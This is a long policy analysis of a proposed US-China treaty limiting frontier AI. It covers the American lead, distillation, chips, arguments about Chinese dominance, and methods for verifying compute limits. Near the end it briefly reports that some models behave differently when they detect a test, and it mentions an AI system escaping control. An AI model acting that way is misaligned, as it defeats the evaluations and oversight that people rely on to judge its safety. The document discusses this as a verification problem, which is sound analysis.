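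The closest precedent for limiting what a state does with software is the promise Xi and President Obama made in September 2015 that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The following year the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the promise. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise. Washington had threatened sanctions shortly before the two leaders agreed, which gives some support to McGuire's argument about the value of pressure. The promise was hard to verify and came with no agreed penalty for breaking it.

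### How central rules fare inside China

Dodge and Hochberg assume that the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not obey a treaty. But the party also has trouble enforcing rules that it does want companies to obey. China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions had been rising since about 2012, and the next year others traced around half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had probably been using the gas to make insulating foam. Outsiders took about six years to find the violation, but once they had, Chinese authorities cracked down and helped bring emissions down sharply by 2019.

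China's ban on mining Bitcoin is closer to a limit on compute. When the government shut down mines in 2021, the country's measured share of the world's mining computers fell from nearly half to zero within months. By September it was back to about a fifth, according to researchers at Cambridge University, who thought much of this was hidden mining. Some of the drop may never have happened, because miners can disguise where they are. Even so, a determined central government seems to have closed the large sites while many smaller ones carried on.

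Beijing should find frontier AI easier to control because only a handful of Chinese companies can afford to build it. Since 2023, Beijing has required many public chatbots to pass a security review before launch, mostly to control what they tell users. Chinese leaders could probably stop the largest companies from training more powerful models if they wanted to. A project that those leaders chose to protect would threaten an AI treaty more than companies that ignored them.

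### Beijing's suspicions of American motives

Many Chinese critics distrust American motives on AI, just as American hawks distrust China's. China's Commerce Ministry described Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Global Times gathered three Chinese researchers to make a similar case. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, accused Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at once. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

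The ministry was wrong to treat a company executive's essay as American policy, especially when Trump rejected his call for a slowdown. But Xiang describes the essay accurately. A Chinese official could also cite McGuire, who wants to talk about safety while doing everything possible to widen the American lead, and Chu, who values talks partly for what they reveal about Chinese weaknesses. The executive, McGuire and Chu all have reasons that make sense in Washington, but from Beijing their positions look like evidence that safety talks are a way to hold China back.

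China's hostility to Amodei's plan also counts against the view that Beijing mainly wants to slow America down. A government with that aim should have welcomed first steps that would slow only companies in democracies. Perhaps the chip restrictions in the same essay outweighed this benefit, or Chinese officials thought no slowdown would happen. But nothing they said in public encouraged American companies to hold back.

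### Whether America has slowed down while talking

Talks about AI safety do not appear to have slowed America so far. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 16 November, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Disputes over chips remained unresolved after the summit, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said on his return that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

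The only American slowdown that month, Anthropic's six-week delay, came from Amodei's plan, not from anything negotiators had agreed. American policy has been fairly close to what McGuire recommended, with narrow talks and tighter controls, although he would also want to end the H200 licences.

The US has given up more in trade talks. As part of the 2025 truce, Washington agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China suspended new controls on rare earths. The rule was not specifically about AI, but it would have made it harder for Chinese firms to get restricted chips through subsidiaries. Hawks fear this sort of concession, and China won it through its hold over rare earths, without having to promise anything about AI safety.

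The AI dialogue is part of the same trade talks, and the truce expires on 10 January. American negotiators might delay another chip control to save the truce, or Beijing might suspend the incident channel over a tariff dispute. Moving the dialogue and the channel out of the trade talks would reduce both risks.

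## The American lead and the cost of losing it to China

Chip controls matter in those trade talks because they protect the American lead in AI. The case against slowing down depends on how large that lead is and how much losing it would harm the United States. Estimates of the lead published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, it measures the gap between the two countries by counting how long ago the best American model last scored the same as or lower than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it reached fourteen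 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests models for the US government, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI uses a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It assumes that a model of capability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)), and finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

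The next Chinese models came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December overall and one from February at hacking. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated a provisional ECI score for K3 from early results.

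| Measure | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2023 to 2025 | Best on each day | 7 on average |
| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| ECI, provisional | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Other measures suggest that the gap has nearly disappeared. Stanford University's AI Index found that it had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI argued that China had caught up, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with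 U.S* reports. By October its next model, K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026).

### Why the estimates differ

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one (Rogelberg, 2026). Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a percentage difference between them means little. The top scores are around 1,500, so a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56 per cent of the time. The advantage is real but small, and it is better evidence of which answers people like than of which model can finish a long and difficult job.

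Easy tests also hide differences between models. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot train for it. The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro only two months behind, but CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, found it was eight months behind. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among the tasks Chinese models do best.

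Even a good estimate of the lead in months can mislead, because it depends on how fast the frontier is rising as well as on the gap in capability. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. In December 2025 the best American model was almost 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one. The lag in months had fallen much more than the lag in capability because the frontier was rising faster. Epoch AI puts the frontier's long-run pace at 14 points a year, at which 8 points would take about seven months.

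All these figures describe the past. Someone deciding whether to halt needs to know how long China would take to catch up, which in Gan's model is longer than the lead. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. That projection assumes that Chinese laboratories keep improving at the same rate, but they might slow down if American companies stopped giving them better models to learn from.

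The government tests are the best guide to the capabilities that hawks most fear losing, and they show a clear American lead. In July the British and American institutes asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.

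That lead is not secure, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models lagged by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October a DeepSeek model came second in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity ranking, 박 reports. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

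### What distillation contributes

When engineers distil a stronger model, their own model learns from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. The practice is common when the stronger model's owner agrees, but Anthropic did not agree to the Chinese campaigns it documented.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, discussed the limits of distillation with Douthat (2026) in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*. He thinks a beginner could not reach the frontier this way, but one of the better Chinese laboratories could use it to improve in weak areas such as long coding tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is much worse at hacking than at other work. One plausible reason is that American models often refuse to write attacks, which leaves few answers to copy.

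Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at well-known tests, or the ease of following methods that others have already found. This matters for a deal because, if distillation contributes a lot, American companies could already slow China without a treaty by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private, though they would lose customers either way.

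### Chips, power and users

America's lead is much larger in hardware than in models. In a 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found about 75 per cent of the computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the survey covered at most a fifth of the world's total. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot, a Chinese company, used for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's model came out three months later and performed nearly as well, scoring 5 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

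The American company Nvidia designs the best AI chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. America's advantage therefore depends on allies and on an island that Beijing claims. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading alternative to Nvidia, would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia sells millions.

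China has the advantage in electricity. In 2024 it generated about a third of the world's power and the United States about a seventh, and China was adding capacity several times as fast. Chan calls power a major bottleneck for American data centres. China is building some of its data centres in its western provinces, near large supplies of solar and wind energy.

Which country leads in deployment depends on the product. Chinese open models accounted for about 41 per cent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026). ChatGPT is still far ahead among consumers worldwide, while Doubao, with 155 million weekly users, leads within China. Huxiu expects Chinese models to catch up on long coding jobs in another one to two years and to win the trust of businesses abroad in two to four. Caixin Global (2026) reports that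 Stanford's index lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, but that China installed more robots and published more of the most-cited research.

### Who gains from a freeze

Because of these differences, the same freeze could help each country in some ways and hurt it in others. The table covers a case in which both governments stop frontier training and change nothing else.

| | Ahead now | Likely effect of the freeze |
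|---|---|---|
| Models | America | The gap stays, if Chinese companies stop where they are |
| Chips | America and its allies | China's factories narrow the gap |
| Electricity | China | America gets time to build power stations |
| Use of AI | Mixed | Price matters more, which helps cheap Chinese models |

Chips are the hawk's best example. Suppose America starts with ten times China's compute and doubles it every year, while China triples its own. After a three-year freeze, America would have only about three times as much. The gap between the two countries' best models would be the same as before, but China would be in a much better position to race when the freeze ended.

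But China would also build those factories during a race, so it would get the chips with or without a freeze. America would lose the progress it could have made while its hardware advantage was greatest. How much that matters depends on how long the advantage will last. Dodge and Hochberg cite a half-life of five to ten years, which means a three-year freeze would use up between a fifth and a third of the advantage. A hawk who expects tighter export controls to widen the gap has less reason to hurry.

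A deal that also stopped new chip factories, as Forethought suggests, would help America more than a freeze on training alone, and Beijing would presumably want something in return. Electricity is less of a problem, since training also requires chips.

AI use is the hardest thing for a deal to cover, because neither public would want to give up products that already work. American companies could also lose a lot of business. They charge high prices because they have the best models, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was already cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. If the deal capped capability, Chinese companies could reach the cap through distillation and then compete on price. Investors in American laboratories might reasonably oppose such a deal even if it made the country safer.

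### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Chan thinks it is hard to call this a race because the two countries want different things. American companies are betting enormous sums on AGI, he told Douthat, while China puts more effort into cheap, efficient models, robots and everyday services. China's workforce is shrinking, and it wants machines to do factory work. He added that Beijing also treated the internet as something to build into schools, hospitals and government offices.

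Chan's best evidence is Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which Chinese laboratories badly wanted. He argues that a government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as it could before Washington changed its mind. He also doubts that China has a secret crash programme, because such a programme would need so much power and construction that American intelligence would notice.

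But Beijing might also have made the H200 decision to protect its own chip industry, because it expected a long race and feared that America would later cut off its supply. And Chinese laboratories use cheap, efficient models partly because they lack chips, so their present behaviour is poor evidence of what they would do with more. Chan considered this objection and guessed that with better chips Beijing would do more of what it already does, but he admitted that he was not sure.

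Other evidence also counts against Chan. Alibaba's chief has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and Moonshot built Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it by far the largest open-weight model at the time of its release. Chan accepts that China wants to keep pace with American models and that some founders there talk like their American counterparts. Beijing could also change its mind quickly. He recalls how alarmed Chinese officials were when an American-owned program beat the world champion at Go, and again when ChatGPT appeared.

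Douthat put the hawk's case to Chan, saying that if superintelligence is two to six years away, a lead of three to six months over an authoritarian rival could be extremely important, whatever that rival is aiming for today. Chan replied that nobody can know the timeline and that people exaggerate the danger of a Chinese AGI. But he worries about AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons, so he wants to keep the current chip controls. A few months' lead lets American engineers find the security holes in their own systems before a Chinese model can.

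If Chan is right, China would give up little by accepting a cap on superintelligence, and Beijing might agree to one fairly readily. But it would do little to limit the hacking tools, drones and robots that a government focused on deployment would build anyway. Hawks who fear these technologies should judge a deal by whether it covers them.

### From a lead to lasting repression

The strongest political objection to restraint is that a world led by an authoritarian China would be worse than the dangers of racing. It can be set out as follows:

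1. Restraint makes it more likely that China will lead in AI.
2. The leading country gains much more military and economic power than its rivals.
3. China would use that power to coerce other countries and suppress dissent.
4. AI would make this control very hard to reverse.
5. The added harm would be greater than the danger that restraint avoids.

The first premise is true if the deal's limits let Chinese companies catch up, but not if they keep the present gap in both models and chips.

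Amodei argues for the second in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million of them working on strategy, 10 million on drones and 10 million on new weapons. A country three years behind, he writes, could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. But the gaps in the tests above are four to eight months, so his comparison describes a lead several times larger than either country has had lately. The July hacking tests are better evidence, because they found that models that could take over a target were months ahead of one that could not. The number of chips also matters, because a country with more of them can run more copies of its model, as scaling01 points out. A Chinese model that was slightly better but had far less hardware might therefore not bring much power.

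The evidence for the third premise is mostly about repression inside China. Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems. They found that officials bought more after protests and that the purchases helped prevent later ones. Amodei expects stronger AI to make repression much worse, because software could infer intimate details of every citizen's life and armed drones would obey orders that soldiers might refuse.

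But China did not need the world's best AI to buy those cameras. Its government can use existing models on its own citizens whether or not China overtakes America, so racing would not protect them. The case for racing therefore depends on what a leading China would do to people elsewhere. It could sell its methods to other authoritarian governments, and Taiwan has obvious reasons to fear a stronger China. There is much less evidence that Beijing wants to govern distant democracies, or that AI would let it.

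Arbel and Tokson's point that leads in AI are short counts against the fourth premise, because it means lasting dominance would require disabling the rival. A hawk can answer that China would be more willing than America to do that. That may be true, but disabling a rival requires the kind of decisive advantage that no country has yet had.

On the fifth premise, China might also win a race, so only the added risk of Chinese dominance counts against a deal. Critics often count the whole risk. Suppose China has a 20 per cent chance of ending up dominant after a race and a 25 per cent chance after a deal. The deal adds 5 percentage points of risk, but these critics would count all 25. If racing adds 5 points to the chance of losing control of AI, and Chinese dominance would be half as bad as that, the deal is clearly better. Racing would be the better choice only if the deal added more than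 10 points, or more than 5 for someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction.

### What an American victory would protect

Although Amodei wants democracies to lead, he shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that the winner might lose its own democracy. He thinks neither governments nor companies should fully control the technology. He wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against Americans, courts that can shut such weapons down, and limits on the government's use of commercially collected data.

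A hawk can fairly reply that Americans can at least use elections, independent courts and a free press to demand these protections. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to race, because AI may make new laws necessary within months and Congress needs years to pass them. Amodei also complains about this mismatch. For the argument to justify racing, the hawk would have to show that the protections can keep up with AI.

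Racing also makes model weights easier to steal, because American companies have less time to improve their security when they move faster. Hawks have a strong answer, which is that China would still need enough chips to run a stolen model widely, and that hackers can also attack the servers where a paused laboratory keeps its weights. Both sides of this debate should therefore want better security, whether or not there is a deal.

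Neither political system benefits if people lose control of AI altogether. Hawks answer that American laboratories are more likely to keep control because they are more careful. Some evidence suggests that they are more careful about misuse. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software exploits in ten tests, and that it answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than American models. Anyone who downloads it can also remove its safeguards. But these tests don't measure whether a model would obey its developer.

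America still has good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, since a Chinese company that reached the frontier first might publish its model for anyone to use. A faster American programme would not prevent that, but an agreement could if it barred both countries from releasing the weights of models above a certain capability level.

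## Whether limits on AI could be verified

A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would be easy to police, because anyone can see a public release. Most other limits cover work that companies and governments do in private. Dodge and Hochberg objected to "count-and-cap" treaties because a dual-use model can turn from lawful to banned work without any change an inspector could see. Critics can add that anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, and that as algorithms improve, work that needs a huge data centre this year may need a much smaller one later.

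Vaynman and Volpe (2023) generalize the objection in *Dual Use Deception*. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use them. Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but nuclear technology has few uses, so a state can let inspectors into its reactors without exposing the rest of its armed forces. Cyber weapons and space technology are hard to distinguish from civilian products and have uses almost everywhere, and governments have rarely managed to limit such technologies. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in this group, which they call the "dead zone", and advise governments to limit behaviour instead of capabilities.

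This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI, but a cap on frontier training would apply whatever the model was for. To enforce such a cap, inspectors would have to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them to train models.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could start at the factories, because the supply chain depends on TSMC and ASML, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a system that would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think the system is technically sufficient today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. It is also one of the less intrusive proposals, since inspectors would learn about chip production but not about AI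 models.

Once the chips are installed, inspectors can count them and put up cameras to check that nobody removes them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin this immediately if they allowed foreign inspectors in. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its rough location, which servers around the world would check by timing its replies. This requires chips whose secret keys a government cannot extract, and existing chips may not be secure enough to prevent that.

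Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI catalogue that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so if factories kept running under a treaty, new chips would soon outnumber the missing ones. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

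### What smuggling reveals

American export controls have already tested whether officials can keep track of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000. An earlier working paper, announced by the American think tank CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

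Some of the alleged smuggling schemes were very large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. They did not charge the company. Federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, notes that illegal exports have apparently continued even though Washington has relaxed its restrictions.

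A hawk has good reason to distrust any Chinese declaration of how many chips the country has, because outsiders can check the total only roughly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates, one based on chip supplies and the other on the work Chinese companies need chips for. They came to 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the second came with a warning that both may be wrong. Even an estimate accurate to within 5 per cent could miss about 140,000 chips, enough for a very large secret project.

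Smuggling shows that sales records are unreliable, but it does not show that inspectors inside China would fail to find the data centres. Smugglers had to deceive exporters and customs officers outside China, but once the chips arrived, their buyers did not have to hide them from foreign inspectors, because there were none. Trade also leaves records that smugglers do not control. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* treats the difference as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

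### Finding a secret data centre

Either country can use satellites to look for large data centres in the other without its permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

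Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips if a government actively hid it, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, especially with help from informants.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit on training runs. Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table is based on the assumption that training uses 40 per cent of that.

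| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 660,000 | 1 hour | 6 weeks |

A hidden site that satellites might just miss could break the stricter limit in days but would need years to break the looser one, so the looser limit is much easier to verify. But it allows far more powerful models, and it weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

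Scher and colleagues would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. No known method could find every cluster that small. The rule would still be useful because inspectors who found an unmonitored cluster above the limit would not have to prove what it was for.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors with access to a data centre would need to confirm that nobody was training a forbidden model there. The crudest method is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This reveals almost nothing about the owner's work, but customers lose the service. Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise that limits how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, because text involves little data, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need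 access to the building but not to any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the method would require only small changes to existing equipment.

A more precise method is to have the owner log everything the chips do, then rerun a random sample of that work to see whether the results match. Two rivals would need a computer that both trusted to do the rerunning without leaking secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would supply the evidence for these checks. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data, of all the data that passes through. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the owner to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. With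 3,200 random checks, they would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who had misreported one record in a thousand.

The device would split the light in the optical cables so that each government could check the other's equipment with its own, without having to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the full design in hardware, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. They also acknowledge that the design would leave some ways to send out hidden information. In the worst case, the largest of these could carry a one-terabyte model out of a huge data centre in under three days.

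Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would place a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would record or restrict what the chip did, and disable it if someone tampered with the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how rival governments could trust such a device. The governments could design it together and justify every choice, or each could supply its own processor, with the chip locking if the two disagreed. A secret weakness in one country's processor would then be much less useful, because the other processor would still have to agree.

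Governments would also have to check that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in every thousand. If a country slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. But they note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a model's weights, and the test would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it. Random testing is much better at preventing large-scale illegal training than at preventing the theft of weights.

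Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEGs in less than two years, then add it to existing chips, but they said most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that treaty proposals still depend on tools that do not yet exist at the standard governance requires, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Foreign inspectors with ongoing access can replace some of these tools, so governments that want to act sooner would have to accept more intrusion.

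### Research and use

A cap on training would become less effective if research continued, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that advances frontier AI. A research ban is much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

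Scher lists 28 measures that might help with verification. Whistleblower rewards, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are ready now. A US programme that rewards reports of financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments would know roughly whom to watch. Auditors could work full-time inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other measures are more intrusive, such as lie detectors and monitoring software on researchers' computers, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression.

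Scher's most promising idea is for inspectors to review the code for every large training run in monitored data centres, looking for methods that nobody knew before the ban. This could work even if nobody found the research itself, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on many chips. A secret team might still make discoveries, but it could not use them in those data centres without risking exposure. The protection would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre, which Scher regards as the hardest problem. AI will probably make that problem worse, because a secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, but may need only chips once AI systems can do the research.

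Some limits on how people use AI are easier to check than others. Companies already run software that looks for banned requests to their models, and Scher suggests extending it to AI research. It is much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the software checks every request. Countries could also test each other's models for dangerous abilities on secure chips that keep the model and the questions secret. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test.

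A promise about military use is even harder to verify. Inspectors would have to see inside command systems to confirm that a human controlled every nuclear launch decision, and no government is likely to allow that. If countries judged behaviour instead, as Vaynman and Volpe advise, they would learn of a violation only after it had done damage. That may be tolerable for a minor cyberattack, but it would not protect them from an AI system that had already escaped control.

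### When inspectors endanger the country they inspect

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that few arms agreements exist because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help their own country win a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating does not explain the rarity, they argue, because a government that wanted to prove it was complying could let its rival inspect. A workable deal needs enough openness to reassure the inspecting country without endangering the inspected one, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

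Their model shows how much openness the first condition requires. Suppose a secret programme costs *k* in each period and has a chance *λ* of succeeding. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than being caught, and *S* is what the deal is worth to the two countries together, compared with having no deal. Monitors catch a programme that has not yet succeeded with probability *τ*. Leaving out the discount that states place on the future, a deal can deter cheating if

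(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. If *S* is 10, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 10 per cent, monitors must catch at least a third of secret programmes in each period, rising to seven eighths if *λ* is 20 per cent. Because AI could advance quickly and bring large gains, an AI treaty may need more openness than a treaty on weapons that develop more slowly.

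The two conditions conflicted in Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's fear that America would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. America took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. By contrast, most Cold War agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor from outside, so neither had to accept inspectors.

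Frontier AI companies have a lot to hide, including model weights, training methods and customers' data. The two countries would also fear different losses. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for closed states, because inspectors can expose weaknesses that the government hides from its own people as well as from foreigners. China fits that description, but an open society could also lose a great deal if foreign inspectors read its companies' code, since America's lead depends partly on training methods that Chinese engineers would like to copy. Each government would also worry that the other could use a list of its data centres to choose targets.

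The seriousness of this conflict depends on what inspectors need to see. Counting chips at a factory reveals very little about how an American company trains its models, but reading the code reveals almost everything. Hashes and flexHEGs are valuable mainly because they let inspectors learn whether someone broke a rule without learning much else. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty would risk leaking sensitive information. So even a hawk who trusted China to comply could refuse a treaty that required Chinese inspectors to read American code.

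Coe and Vaynman assume that a country can make cheating visible by opening itself up enough. This is plausible for chip factories and large data centres, but doubtful for a research project run on eight chips, which inspectors might miss even if they could go anywhere in the country. For such projects, greater openness would expose more secrets without giving the other side the assurance it wanted.

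### If chips can be denied, they can be counted

Dodge and Hochberg's chip embargo depends on a few companies, which could also tell a treaty body how many chips they make and where they send them. A hawk who relies on chip controls therefore cannot also claim that there is nothing in AI to count.

Hawks answer that an embargo can work despite leaks that might defeat a treaty. Even if smuggling supplied a third of China's computing power, the controls may have left China with far fewer chips than it would have bought legally. But by the figures in the table, 660,000 hidden chips working together could exceed even the looser treaty limit in six weeks.

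This answer is correct, but it is not enough to prove the hawks' case. A site with 660,000 chips would use hundreds of megawatts, so satellites could find it even if nobody had tracked the chips on their way there. The serious danger comes from chips spread across many smaller sites, and it is growing as methods for training models across several sites at once improve. Treaty inspectors would also have access to the buildings, whereas officials enforcing an embargo work against a government that wants the chips and keeps those officials out of the country. In Gan's model, inspections need only be likely enough to catch cheating that it isn't worth the risk, without burdening either government more than it thinks the treaty is worth.

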